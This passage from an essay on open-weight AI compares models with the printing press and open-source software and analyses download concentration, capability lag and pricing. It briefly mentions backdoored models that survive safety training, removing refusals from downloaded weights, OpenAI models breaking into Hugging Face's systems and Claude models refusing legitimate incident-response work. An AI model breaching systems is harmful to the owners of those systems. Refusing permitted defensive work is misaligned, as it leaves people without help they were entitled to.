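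The religious wars did far more damage. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed several million people. Print was one of several causes of the wars, along with the ambitions of princes and disputes about succession. Early printing cities in Germany grew more slowly than other German cities between 1500 and 1800, which Dittmar links to the Thirty Years' War. He does not treat the wars as independent of print, because print had helped to spread the religious division behind them.

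Cowen may still be right that print did more good than harm, but he is judging it more than five centuries later, when its benefits have had time to accumulate. Someone living in Germany in 1640, during the Thirty Years' War, could reasonably have disagreed.

### Did print do this by itself?

Historians also dispute how much of the change came from the technology. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print let scholars in different cities work from nearly identical texts for the first time. They could compare astronomical tables, report errors to the printer and expect corrections in the next edition, whereas scribes usually added new mistakes when they copied a text.

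Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less reliable than this suggests. Pirates published altered versions, printers changed pages during a print run, and readers often couldn't tell which edition to trust. In his view, print became trustworthy because guilds, learned societies and careful publishers worked for generations to make it so. The media theorist Jeff Jarvis similarly says in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* that people at first distrusted print because anyone could produce a pamphlet.

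Eisenstein and Johns were partly explaining different things. Rubin accepts that handwritten copying survived for more than a century after Gutenberg, but says his argument depends only on how quickly a press could reproduce a text. Luther's ideas could spread through bad editions, but science needed good ones, and the institutions Johns describes mattered more for producing them. If Johns is right, distributing a new technology brings its dangers at once, but some of its benefits come only after people have built ways to check what it produces.

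### How AI differs from a press

In the early sixteenth century, a full set of printing equipment cost what a craftsman earned in four to ten years. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that would be $240,000 to $600,000. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, nearly 1,700 years of that wage. But he says hundreds of companies could afford even a billion dollars. That is far fewer than Dittmar's 7,000 printing firms, which served a much smaller and poorer population.

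A press also kept its value, because printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800 and a printer with old equipment could still compete. A frontier model may lose its lead within weeks, and its successor usually costs more. Downloading a model therefore saves the cost of training only until the next one appears. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that computers have grown smaller and more widely distributed since the 1970s, but AI systems are growing and moving into larger data centres.

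Print dispersed influence even though few people owned a press. Most people in 1500 could not read, but thousands of independent printing firms competed to supply readers and those who heard texts read aloud. AI, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of users, each of whom can ask a model for a text that nobody has written before, but only a small number of companies can build the best models.

Closed AI models also differ from printed books because their providers can change them after release and see how people use them. A printer cannot rewrite a book after selling it or see which pages its owner reads, and a developer has no such control over downloaded weights. Horasis' *The New Landlords* likens removing a model's safeguards to rebinding a book without its warning pages. Because nobody can recall the copies, the essay recommends testing what the worst user could do with a model before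 releasing its weights.

Presses spread quickly by the standards of the time, but they took fifty years to reach about one in nine of the cities in Dittmar's data. Even in cities that had presses, readers needed time to find uses for them. Jarvis points out that the essay, the modern novel and the newspaper did not appear until around 1600. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, people on every continent could download them the same day. Useful applications can spread just as fast, but courts, schools and regulators have much less time to adjust.

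The most important difference between printing and AI is that a book needs a person to act on it. Prosecuting someone for witchcraft, as the *Malleus* urged, required accusers, a magistrate, a jailer and an executioner, and in many places such people refused to take part. An AI system that can operate other software may carry out a task itself, so its owner has fewer people to persuade. Howard objects that a model only calculates numbers and can do no harm until someone connects it to something. This is true, but a person who wants to do harm can make that connection.

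This also limits Palmer's reassurance about fakes. She argues that each generation learns to see through the propaganda of the last, and that old advertisements now look quaint. Readers may well learn to doubt AI-written propaganda in the same way. But scepticism won't stop software from breaking into a hospital's computers, because the attack doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

Finally, people could answer a harmful pamphlet with another pamphlet. The witch trials show how slowly this could work, but each trial was local, and a city that changed its mind could stop. A successful attack on an electricity grid, or a pathogen made with a model's help, could do most of its damage before anyone responded. Defenders will have AI too, but whether they can move quickly enough depends on the kind of attack, and we can't learn the answer from the history of print.

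### What the history supports

The analogy holds up best as a warning about gatekeepers. Catholics and Protestants, kings and parliaments all controlled the press to protect their own position, and established printers helped them in return for a monopoly. This pattern is not specific to printing. A government that could tell three AI companies what their models may output would have an easier task than the Stationers' searchers, who had to find hidden presses one by one. The history is therefore a good reason to want many independent AI suppliers and to distrust any official who approves answers in advance.

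The comparison with printing gives less support to releasing the weights of every model. In Dittmar and Seabold's study, cities with more competing printing firms produced more Protestant works, but those firms sold books without giving away their presses. Some limits on AI are also not censorship, although *When Gatekeepers Panic* (2026) implies otherwise by comparing American proposals to regulate AI with the French authorities' attack on the *Encyclopédie*. A rule against releasing a model that can attack a power station restricts a capability, unlike a rule against describing a political scandal, which restricts ideas. Officials may still be tempted to present a restriction on ideas as a restriction on a capability.

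Wide access to print was not safe for the people whom witch-hunters tried. The slow spread of presses and the need for human helpers limited the damage, but both are weaker protections with AI. The history of print therefore doesn't support the claim that wide access to AI will be safe. Instead of licensing, Milton proposed letting people publish and punishing the harmful cases afterwards. That remains a sensible rule for most uses of AI, but it assumes that the authorities can find the culprit and that the harm is small enough to deal with after it happens.

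## How far does the case for open-source software apply to AI models?

In the open letter of July 2026, Microsoft and the other signatories compared open AI models with open-source software. This is a closer analogy than the printing press, because programs and model weights are both files that anyone can copy. The signatories recalled the programmers of the 1980s who rejected the idea that software would improve only under tight corporate control. They pointed out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military uses. Microsoft once took the opposite view, and in 2001 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called the open-source operating system Linux a cancer.

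### How open-source software disperses power

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. They usually translate it into machine instructions that few people can follow. Sellers of closed software normally supply only the machine instructions. Open-source projects also publish the source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

OpenSSL, for example, is a free program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. A bank that uses it can check how it handles passwords and change the program without asking anyone. Copies cost almost nothing, so a small bank can use the same program as a large one. If the bank's programmers fix a bug, they can send the fix to the project's maintainers, who may add it to the version everyone downloads.

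Users who lose confidence in the maintainers can copy all of a project's code and start a rival version, known as a fork. Programmers from OpenBSD, another free operating system, did this to OpenSSL in April 2014 and released their version, LibreSSL, in July. Maintainers who neglect their users, or a company that takes over a project and starts charging for it, may therefore lose those users to a fork. This threat restrains maintainers even if nobody carries it out, which makes it a good example of what Philip Pettit calls antipower.

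### What open-source software is worth

Multiplying price by quantity gives anything free a value of zero, so *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimated what it would cost to replace open-source software. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) describes their method. They used scans of software products at tens of thousands of companies, and of nearly nine million websites, to identify which packages firms use. They counted each package's lines of code, estimated how long the code would take to write, and priced that time using wages around the world.

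Hoffmann and his colleagues concluded that writing all the widely used open-source packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every firm had to write each package it used for itself, the total would be $8.8 trillion, or between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion under other assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they inferred that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist.

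Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that firms would not all rewrite the same programs, because someone would write them once and sell them. An appendix to *The Value of Open Source Software* considers a single seller and arrives at only $177 million. That figure is also hard to accept, since it is less than a twentieth of the $4.15 billion cost of writing the software. The $4.15 billion estimate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on guessing what firms would do without free software. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, sponsored the original study, and Whitacre worked for a software company, Sentry.

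It is also the more useful number for comparing open-source software with AI, since it would pay for only about four training runs at $1 billion each. People wrote open-source software in small pieces over decades, and much of it stays useful for years. With a frontier model, a single developer has to spend most of the money at once, and the model becomes outdated much sooner.

Open-source software also depends on a fairly small group of developers, though far more people have the right to change the code. Hoffmann and his colleagues found that 5 per cent of the developers in their data, about 3,000 people, produced more than 93 per cent of the value on either measure.

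### Does openness make software secure?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Two failures in open-source security show when this is true.

The first, Heartbleed, was an accident. In 2012 OpenSSL gained a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. But OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public for two years before researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon reported the problem in April 2014.

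The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only two people had studied the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug into OpenSSL, a program of 429,699 lines: the developer who wrote it and the one who accepted it. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the next Heartbleed bug lurking?* reports that OpenSSL had 11 developers, only one of them full-time, and had received $2,000 in donations the previous year. Any company that relied on OpenSSL could have read the code, but each had reason to leave that to someone else. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?* reports that 19 companies promised almost $4 million for critical open-source projects after the bug was found, and the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

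The second failure was an attack on xz, a compression program that many versions of Linux include. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements in 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow. He eventually made Tan a fellow maintainer. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

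Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor about a month later. While running speed tests, he noticed that failed logins used too much processor time (Alden, 2024, *How the XZ backdoor works*). Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, went back to older code the same day. The compromised release had reached mostly test versions.

*Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that some people thought the episode proved the strength of open development, while others thought only incredible luck had prevented a disaster. LWN thinks both can be right. Freund was lucky to notice the delay, but he could then inspect the software to find the cause. Closed software has been no safer from patient attackers. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds learned that intruders had hidden a backdoor in its software updates, which thousands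 of customers had already installed.

Tan also kept the malicious code out of the part of xz that people could easily read. Some of it was in a file that Tan added to the release but left out of the public source code, and some was in test files made of raw data, which reviewers could open but not read. The project's notes had long included a warning that, for many of the test files, there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves".

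### Weights can be run but not read

A model's weights have the same problem as those test files. Nobody wrote the numbers by hand, and a single weight means almost nothing. A person reading one line per second could finish the OpenSSL of 2014 in five days. Reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one per second would take almost 89,000 years, and the reader would still not know what the model does.

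The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* similarly contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. People wrote the kernel and can reliably rebuild the working program from its source code. Even an AI model's own developers have trouble repeating its training and getting the same result.

Outsiders who hold the weights can still test the model on millions of questions, record the calculations inside it, and compare it with earlier versions. The July letter's signatories are right that this allows more scrutiny than a closed service does, but the parallel with software security is weaker than they suggest. A reviewer who found the Heartbleed fault could point to the missing check and show that adding it fixed the fault, whereas a tester who finds a dangerous answer usually can't tell which other questions would produce one. When Hubinger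 and colleagues built hidden behaviour into a model, standard safety training did not reliably remove it.

### Improvements that do not add up

Open-source projects get better partly because many people's fixes end up in the same program. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) examined whether this also happens with models by comparing 1.43 million software projects on GitHub with 1.44 million models on Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish their work. The software projects had more than 100 times as much interaction between contributors. Almost 99 per cent of those who contributed directly to a model were members of the organisation that published it or Hugging Face staff.

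Model users were still active. They asked how to run the models and compared their performance, whereas software users more often reported faults and suggested features. People who improve a model usually publish the result as a separate model, which doesn't count as a contribution to the original, so the low figures don't mean that nobody improves the models.

Researchers have looked for ways to combine these separate versions afterwards. The simplest, called task arithmetic, subtracts the original weights from each fine-tuned version and adds all the differences back to the original:

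merged weights = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …]

Here W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ and W₂ for the fine-tuned versions, and λ for the strength of the combined change. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in a version tuned for programming and 0.48 in one tuned for Japanese. With λ set to 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51, which differs from the value in both tuned versions. The merged model may keep both skills if most of the changes affect different weights or agree, but one or both skills may get worse if the changes conflict.

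*Model Merging* (2026) describes merging as popular among open-model developers, who can now combine a model that programs with one that knows Japanese to get one that programs in Japanese. But merging can also destroy the abilities it was meant to combine, which *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) calls "merging collapse".

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) ran the test closest to ordinary open-source practice in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four open-weight models and 12 fine-tuned versions of each, which different people had published for their own purposes. They merged these versions in various combinations, using six methods, and evaluated the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest method, reliably beat both the original model and the best single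 version, and its average gain was generally below 1 per cent. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might merge better. Still, the result suggests that merging many people's separate work on a model won't improve it much, unlike combining many people's repairs to software.

Another approach keeps the models separate and has them work together. *MoCo* (2026) reports that such systems solve some problems that the individual models fail to solve. This makes better use of many people's work, but many of these methods require the user to run several models instead of one.

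### The cost of the next version

OpenBSD's programmers could fork OpenSSL with ordinary computers and their own time. Anyone may also fork an open-weight model by fine-tuning it and publishing the result, but this doesn't give them the means to train its successor. Jeremy Howard estimated that GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, which is already far more than volunteers can raise. More than a thousand volunteers built BLOOM, but with money from the French government.

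Developers also keep much of the necessary knowledge to themselves. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), based on interviews with people from 14 open language-model projects, found that many organisations keep their methods for pre-training, the long first stage of training, secret for competitive reasons. Projects also often end before outsiders can become regular contributors. An interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group said that many projects "just appear for one or two months" and then disappear.

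This gives AI developers less reason than open-source maintainers to fear that dissatisfied users will start a rival project. Users who dislike a developer's next model have the legal right to keep the old one and improve it, but they lack the money to keep it competitive, and competitors with larger budgets will soon overtake them.

### Copies that nobody can correct

Weights are almost as easy to copy as programs, so releasing them is irreversible. The developer can delete the original file, end the licence or ask websites to remove their copies, but a copy on someone else's disk will still run without contacting the developer. The letter's signatories also concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

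Open-source software has the same limitation, since OpenSSL's developers couldn't make anyone install the repair for Heartbleed. But server owners had a strong reason to install it, because the flaw exposed their own data and their customers'. Someone with a copy of an AI model, by contrast, may want the flaw. If testers discover after release that a model can help design a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to make a pathogen will keep the old version. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

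Flaws that harm the holder are easier to correct. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, hospitals will gladly replace it, although they will have to repeat their own fine-tuning on the new version. The developer of a closed model could correct it for every hospital at once. That power is useful in an emergency, but it also left the newspaper in the earlier example dependent on its provider.

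### What does carry over

Open-weight AI models keep several of the practical benefits of open-source software. An organisation that runs one on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its own work. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a 2026 newsletter article, says this may take only hours on one powerful chip. The organisation also decides when to stop using the model. By contrast, the article notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, customers had to move their applications to another model or let them stop working.

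Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait for answers from a distant data centre or stop when the connection fails. It also describes Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face first asked Claude models for help, but they refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. An open-weight model based on one from the Chinese company Z.ai then did the work. Whether such cases outweigh the help that attackers get is a separate question, as is the cost of the machines.

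These benefits address the complaint about freedom better than the complaint about competition. The newspaper keeps them as long as its current model is good enough, but they give it no influence over the next model.

### The dispute over the definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it issued a definition of open-source AI. Under the AI definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

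The definition doesn't require developers to share their training data, as BigDATAwire (2024) pointed out. It requires only a full description of the data and a list of where to obtain what is publicly available. In its published answers, the OSI goes a little further and says that developers must share any data that the law lets everyone copy and share.

Some critics regard this as a surrender, because outsiders can't reproduce or fully examine a model without its training data. The OSI replies that developers often can't legally share their data. Hospitals can't publish patients' records, for instance, and European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, as All Things Open explains. The OSI also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

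Others object to a single threshold for openness. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that the OSI should have described a spectrum of openness (*New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*). Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) also list the simple division into open and closed as one of the difficulties of adapting the software definition to AI.

The definition excludes many models that their makers call open. When volunteers tested it, Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed, while Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, passed. EleutherAI's director welcomed the definition in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. But the OSI says it will review only legal documents, not individual systems, so a company could call its model open-source without anyone having checked.

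How much the training data matter depends on what someone wants to do with the model. The weights are enough for a company that only wants to adapt it, but a researcher trying to find out why its answers are slanted, or whether it was trained on pirated books, needs the data much more. Neither could afford to retrain a frontier model from scratch, even if its developer released everything the critics demand.

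### Open models and large companies

In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI. They accept that the most open systems allow some outside scrutiny and let people reuse and extend existing models. But building and running AI at scale also requires data, labour, development tools and computing power, and a few large companies control much of this. In an earlier paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they complained that the promises of open-source software "are now being projected onto 'open' AI".

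Widder and his colleagues also explain why a large company may gain from giving things away. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit with which much of the industry builds its models. Developers who learn PyTorch produce work that fits easily into Meta's systems, and Meta can hire people who already know its tools. A cloud company can earn money whenever customers rent its machines to run a free model. Companies may also cite their openness when they ask governments for lighter rules. (The critics have interests too. Whittaker runs Signal, a messaging service that competes with Meta's WhatsApp, and West helps lead the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.)

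A company can release code openly and still keep a good deal of control, as Google has with Android, its operating system for phones. Phone makers may copy Android's core code, but most also want Google's app store, and Google attached conditions to supplying it. The European Commission fined Google over some of those conditions in 2018.

Open weights can still benefit the public. Linux also serves Google, Amazon and IBM, and people with no connection to them still benefit from it. The argument of Widder and his colleagues is strongest against the claim that publishing weights is enough to spread power, and much weaker against publishing them as one measure among several.

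### Meta's changes of course

Volunteers can't pay for frontier models, so open-weight development depends on sponsors, who may change their minds, as Meta has more than once. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "necessary for a positive AI future" and said it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. He also said that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, didn't depend on selling access to models, so giving away Llama cost it little revenue.

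In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025) points out in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* that this was not a complete reversal, since Zuckerberg had said the year before that a large enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, without publishing its weights or an account of its methods.

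In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reported that developers would also get access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta did not release that model's weights. Meta may be keeping its stronger model closed for safety or for money. Once it sells access to its best models, giving them away would cost it revenue, a loss it could ignore in 2024. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

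People who had already downloaded Llama could keep using it after Meta decided not to release the weights of Muse Spark. The newsletter article argues that the decision also did little damage to open-weight AI as a whole, because five other large developers were still releasing strong models. Having several developers protects users against one company's change of mind, but the others may also stop if releases begin to cost them sales or their governments object. When a company stops paying for work on Linux, the remaining contributors can continue from the same code. Users of an open-weight model can keep the version they have if its developer stops releasing weights, but a better one has to come from another organisation that can afford to train it and is willing to give it away.

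## Have downloadable models reduced concentration so far?

The protection open-weight models give depends on how many organisations supply them and whether customers would switch to them. Most of the evidence comes from two websites. Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which records downloads. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, records which models its customers use and what each costs.

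### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The models included chatbots as well as models that classify text, draw pictures or transcribe speech. Four of the nine authors worked for Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal records but also an interest in showing that the site matters.

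Raw download counts exaggerate the use of old models, because a lot of software fetches models automatically. The testing software for vLLM, a program for running language models, keeps downloading a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. For their main results they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, since people have usually switched to newer models by then.

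They measured concentration with the HHI and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and approaches 1 if one participant has everything. The HHI depends mainly on the largest shares, while the Gini coefficient depends on the whole distribution. If ten developers have a tenth of the downloads each, the HHI is 0.10 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If another 990 developers join and nobody downloads their models, the HHI stays at 0.10 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.99. On a site where anyone can upload a model, the HHI is therefore the better guide to whether users have several serious alternatives.

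Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had over 90 per cent. Longpre and colleagues put the HHI in 2021 at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these figures are probably swapped. An HHI of 0.6 requires the largest country or developer to have at least 60 per cent of downloads, which is plausible for the United States but not for any single company.

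The image generator Stable Diffusion then brought in thousands of hobbyists, who made small add-ons that made it produce images in particular artistic styles. Models of its type went from less than 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent in about a year. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20 per cent to more than half. The share held by companies of all kinds fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while that of people with no affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

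Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models created in the last year of the study, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent, the first time China had led. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, had 14 per cent between them. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be a cycle, in which a new technology disperses power among many developers until a few new leaders emerge.

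People who download models also know less than they used to about the data those models were trained on. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. These percentages come from a smaller sample of 2,875 popular models that annotators examined by hand, which made up about half of all downloads. Users now have a wider choice of suppliers, but it is harder for them to find out why a model's answers are slanted.

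### What downloads leave out

The most important omission is closed models, which nobody can download. Google and OpenAI kept their best models off Hugging Face, so their declining share there is weak evidence of how much power they have elsewhere. The figures also leave out ChatGPT's users, who grew by hundreds of millions over the same years. AI as a whole could have become more concentrated even as Hugging Face became less so.

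Most downloads are also of small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times as large. Small models are good enough for sorting emails or finding faces in photographs, but having many suppliers of them doesn't give anyone an alternative to the few companies at the frontier.

Download counts also don't show how much a model is used. A bank may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, while a forgotten test program may download another every day. Longpre and colleagues accept this, and recommend using their figures to identify broad trends rather than to measure concentration exactly.

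*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of only about 1,500 prominent language models, which are closer to the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, while American models had 723 million and European models had 163 million. The report grew out of a campaign for American open models, and a Chinese lead helps to justify that campaign.

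By this measure, open language models are very concentrated. In December 2025, Qwen had 87.5 million downloads, compared with 61.3 million for Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three other developers combined. Qwen's 59 per cent share gives the nine developers an HHI of at least 0.35 (0.59²), which is higher than if three firms had equal shares. The comparison omits Google, whose Gemma models are also popular. Small models account for much of Qwen's lead.

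But the leaders have changed quickly. Lambert and Brand describe three periods since ChatGPT appeared, in which first European, then American, then Chinese models had more than half of all downloads. Europe's share of new adaptations of open models, nearly all of it based on Mistral's work, fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent two years later. China could lose its lead too. Two recent American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, have attracted roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of that size.

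China's measured share of downloads depends heavily on the method. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 per cent over the past year, more than twice the figure in Longpre and colleagues' ranking. Repackaging may explain part of the difference. The largest developer in their ranking, with 16.4 per cent, was lmstudio-community, an online group that converts other developers' models into formats that are easier to run. Its downloads count as international, even when the original model is Chinese.

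### The lag behind closed models

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model on a set of tests, then counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. That corresponds to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

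Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months for most of 2025. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testing may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts that may run open models badly.

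The lag also grows every day until the next open model appears. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises results from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who tracked the lag using a fixed version of one index. Most major open models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but by 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind and still the best open model. By then Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had moved further ahead, scoring 368 to Kimi's 337.

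Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on this measure, which is typical. But it beat every closed model at some tasks. NDTV reports that within hours of its launch it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, where people compare models' answers. It came only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), describing an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. On another broad index it matched Claude Opus 4.8 at about half the cost, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

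### When a few months matter

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that the length of task doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

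Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of an open model that can do a seven-hour job and a closed one that can do a twelve-hour job. In *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*, he advises organisations to pay for the closed model's extra capability only when they need it. DoorDash does roughly this, using Kimi for routine tasks and Claude Fable for harder ones.

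For most work, a lag of a few months hardly matters. Once an open model can reliably summarise a clinic's letters, for example, a better closed model adds little for that task. RedMonk took the closed models of November 2025 as its standard for "good enough" and judged that open models reached that level between April and July 2026.

A lead matters much more when its holder is competing against someone. If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls power stations, whoever has it first can exploit them before the defenders have a similar model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts downloadable models' lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months, longer than their lag in general abilities. An AI company can also use its lead to speed up its own research. A faction seeking power may need only one successful operation.

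Published lags also start from the day a closed model becomes available to the public. The company's own staff may have used it for months by then, and the figures leave out models that are never released. They therefore measure how long ordinary customers of closed models keep their advantage, and probably understate how long insiders do.

### How an open model can limit prices

Open-weight models can restrain a closed provider even if few of its customers leave. A customer will stay only if the closed model costs no more than this:

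price of the open alternative + value of the closed model's advantages + cost of switching

Suppose a law firm could get an open model to do its work for $2,000 a month. The firm values the closed model's better answers and support at an extra $3,000 a month, and switching would cost another $1,000 a month when spread over a year. The closed provider can charge up to $6,000 a month before switching becomes worthwhile. If a new open model halves the closed model's advantage, that limit falls to $4,500. The firm can use the cheaper alternative to ask for a lower price without switching.

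The first term stays low because many companies can host the same weights and undercut one another's prices. Even the developer can't easily raise the price unless its licence restricts hosting. The second term is much larger for work that no open model can do, so the firm has little bargaining power on its most difficult cases.

### Evidence on prices and use

Nagle and Yue (2025) tested part of this argument in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. On average, open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on a difficult science test. In the summer of 2025 they cost $0.23 per million tokens, 87 per cent less than the $1.86 for closed models. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software.

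They found clear signs of competition among hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

There is much less evidence that open models pushed down the prices of closed ones. Nagle and Yue think this probably happened, but they didn't measure it. Prices within each family of models barely changed during their study, so closed providers weren't cutting the prices of existing products in response to cheaper rivals. They may have responded by releasing new, cheaper models instead.

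Most customers also stayed with closed models. Open models had 21 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and 4 per cent of the revenue. Even after adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed ones. They calculated that customers would have saved about 70 per cent if they had moved from each closed model to an open one that was cheaper and better on tests. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year.

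That figure is a rough guess. OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of the market or less, and test scores leave out reliability, support and customers' reluctance to use foreign models. If these factors matter as much as customers' behaviour implies, the last two terms of the formula are large and the limit on closed models' prices is loose.

Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would rise by only 1 to 3.5 per cent, partly because closed developers sell cheap models too, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. This estimate may understate open models' effect on prices, because it holds closed models' prices constant, and Google may have priced Flash Lite so low because open models exist. The data can't show whether open models lower closed models' prices, which is the central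 question for the price argument.

Some customers do respond to price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud and found that open models were 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of the same ability. Björkegren (2026) reports in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that they also found that the share of open models in one marketplace changed with their relative price and ability. One would expect this if open and closed models compete.

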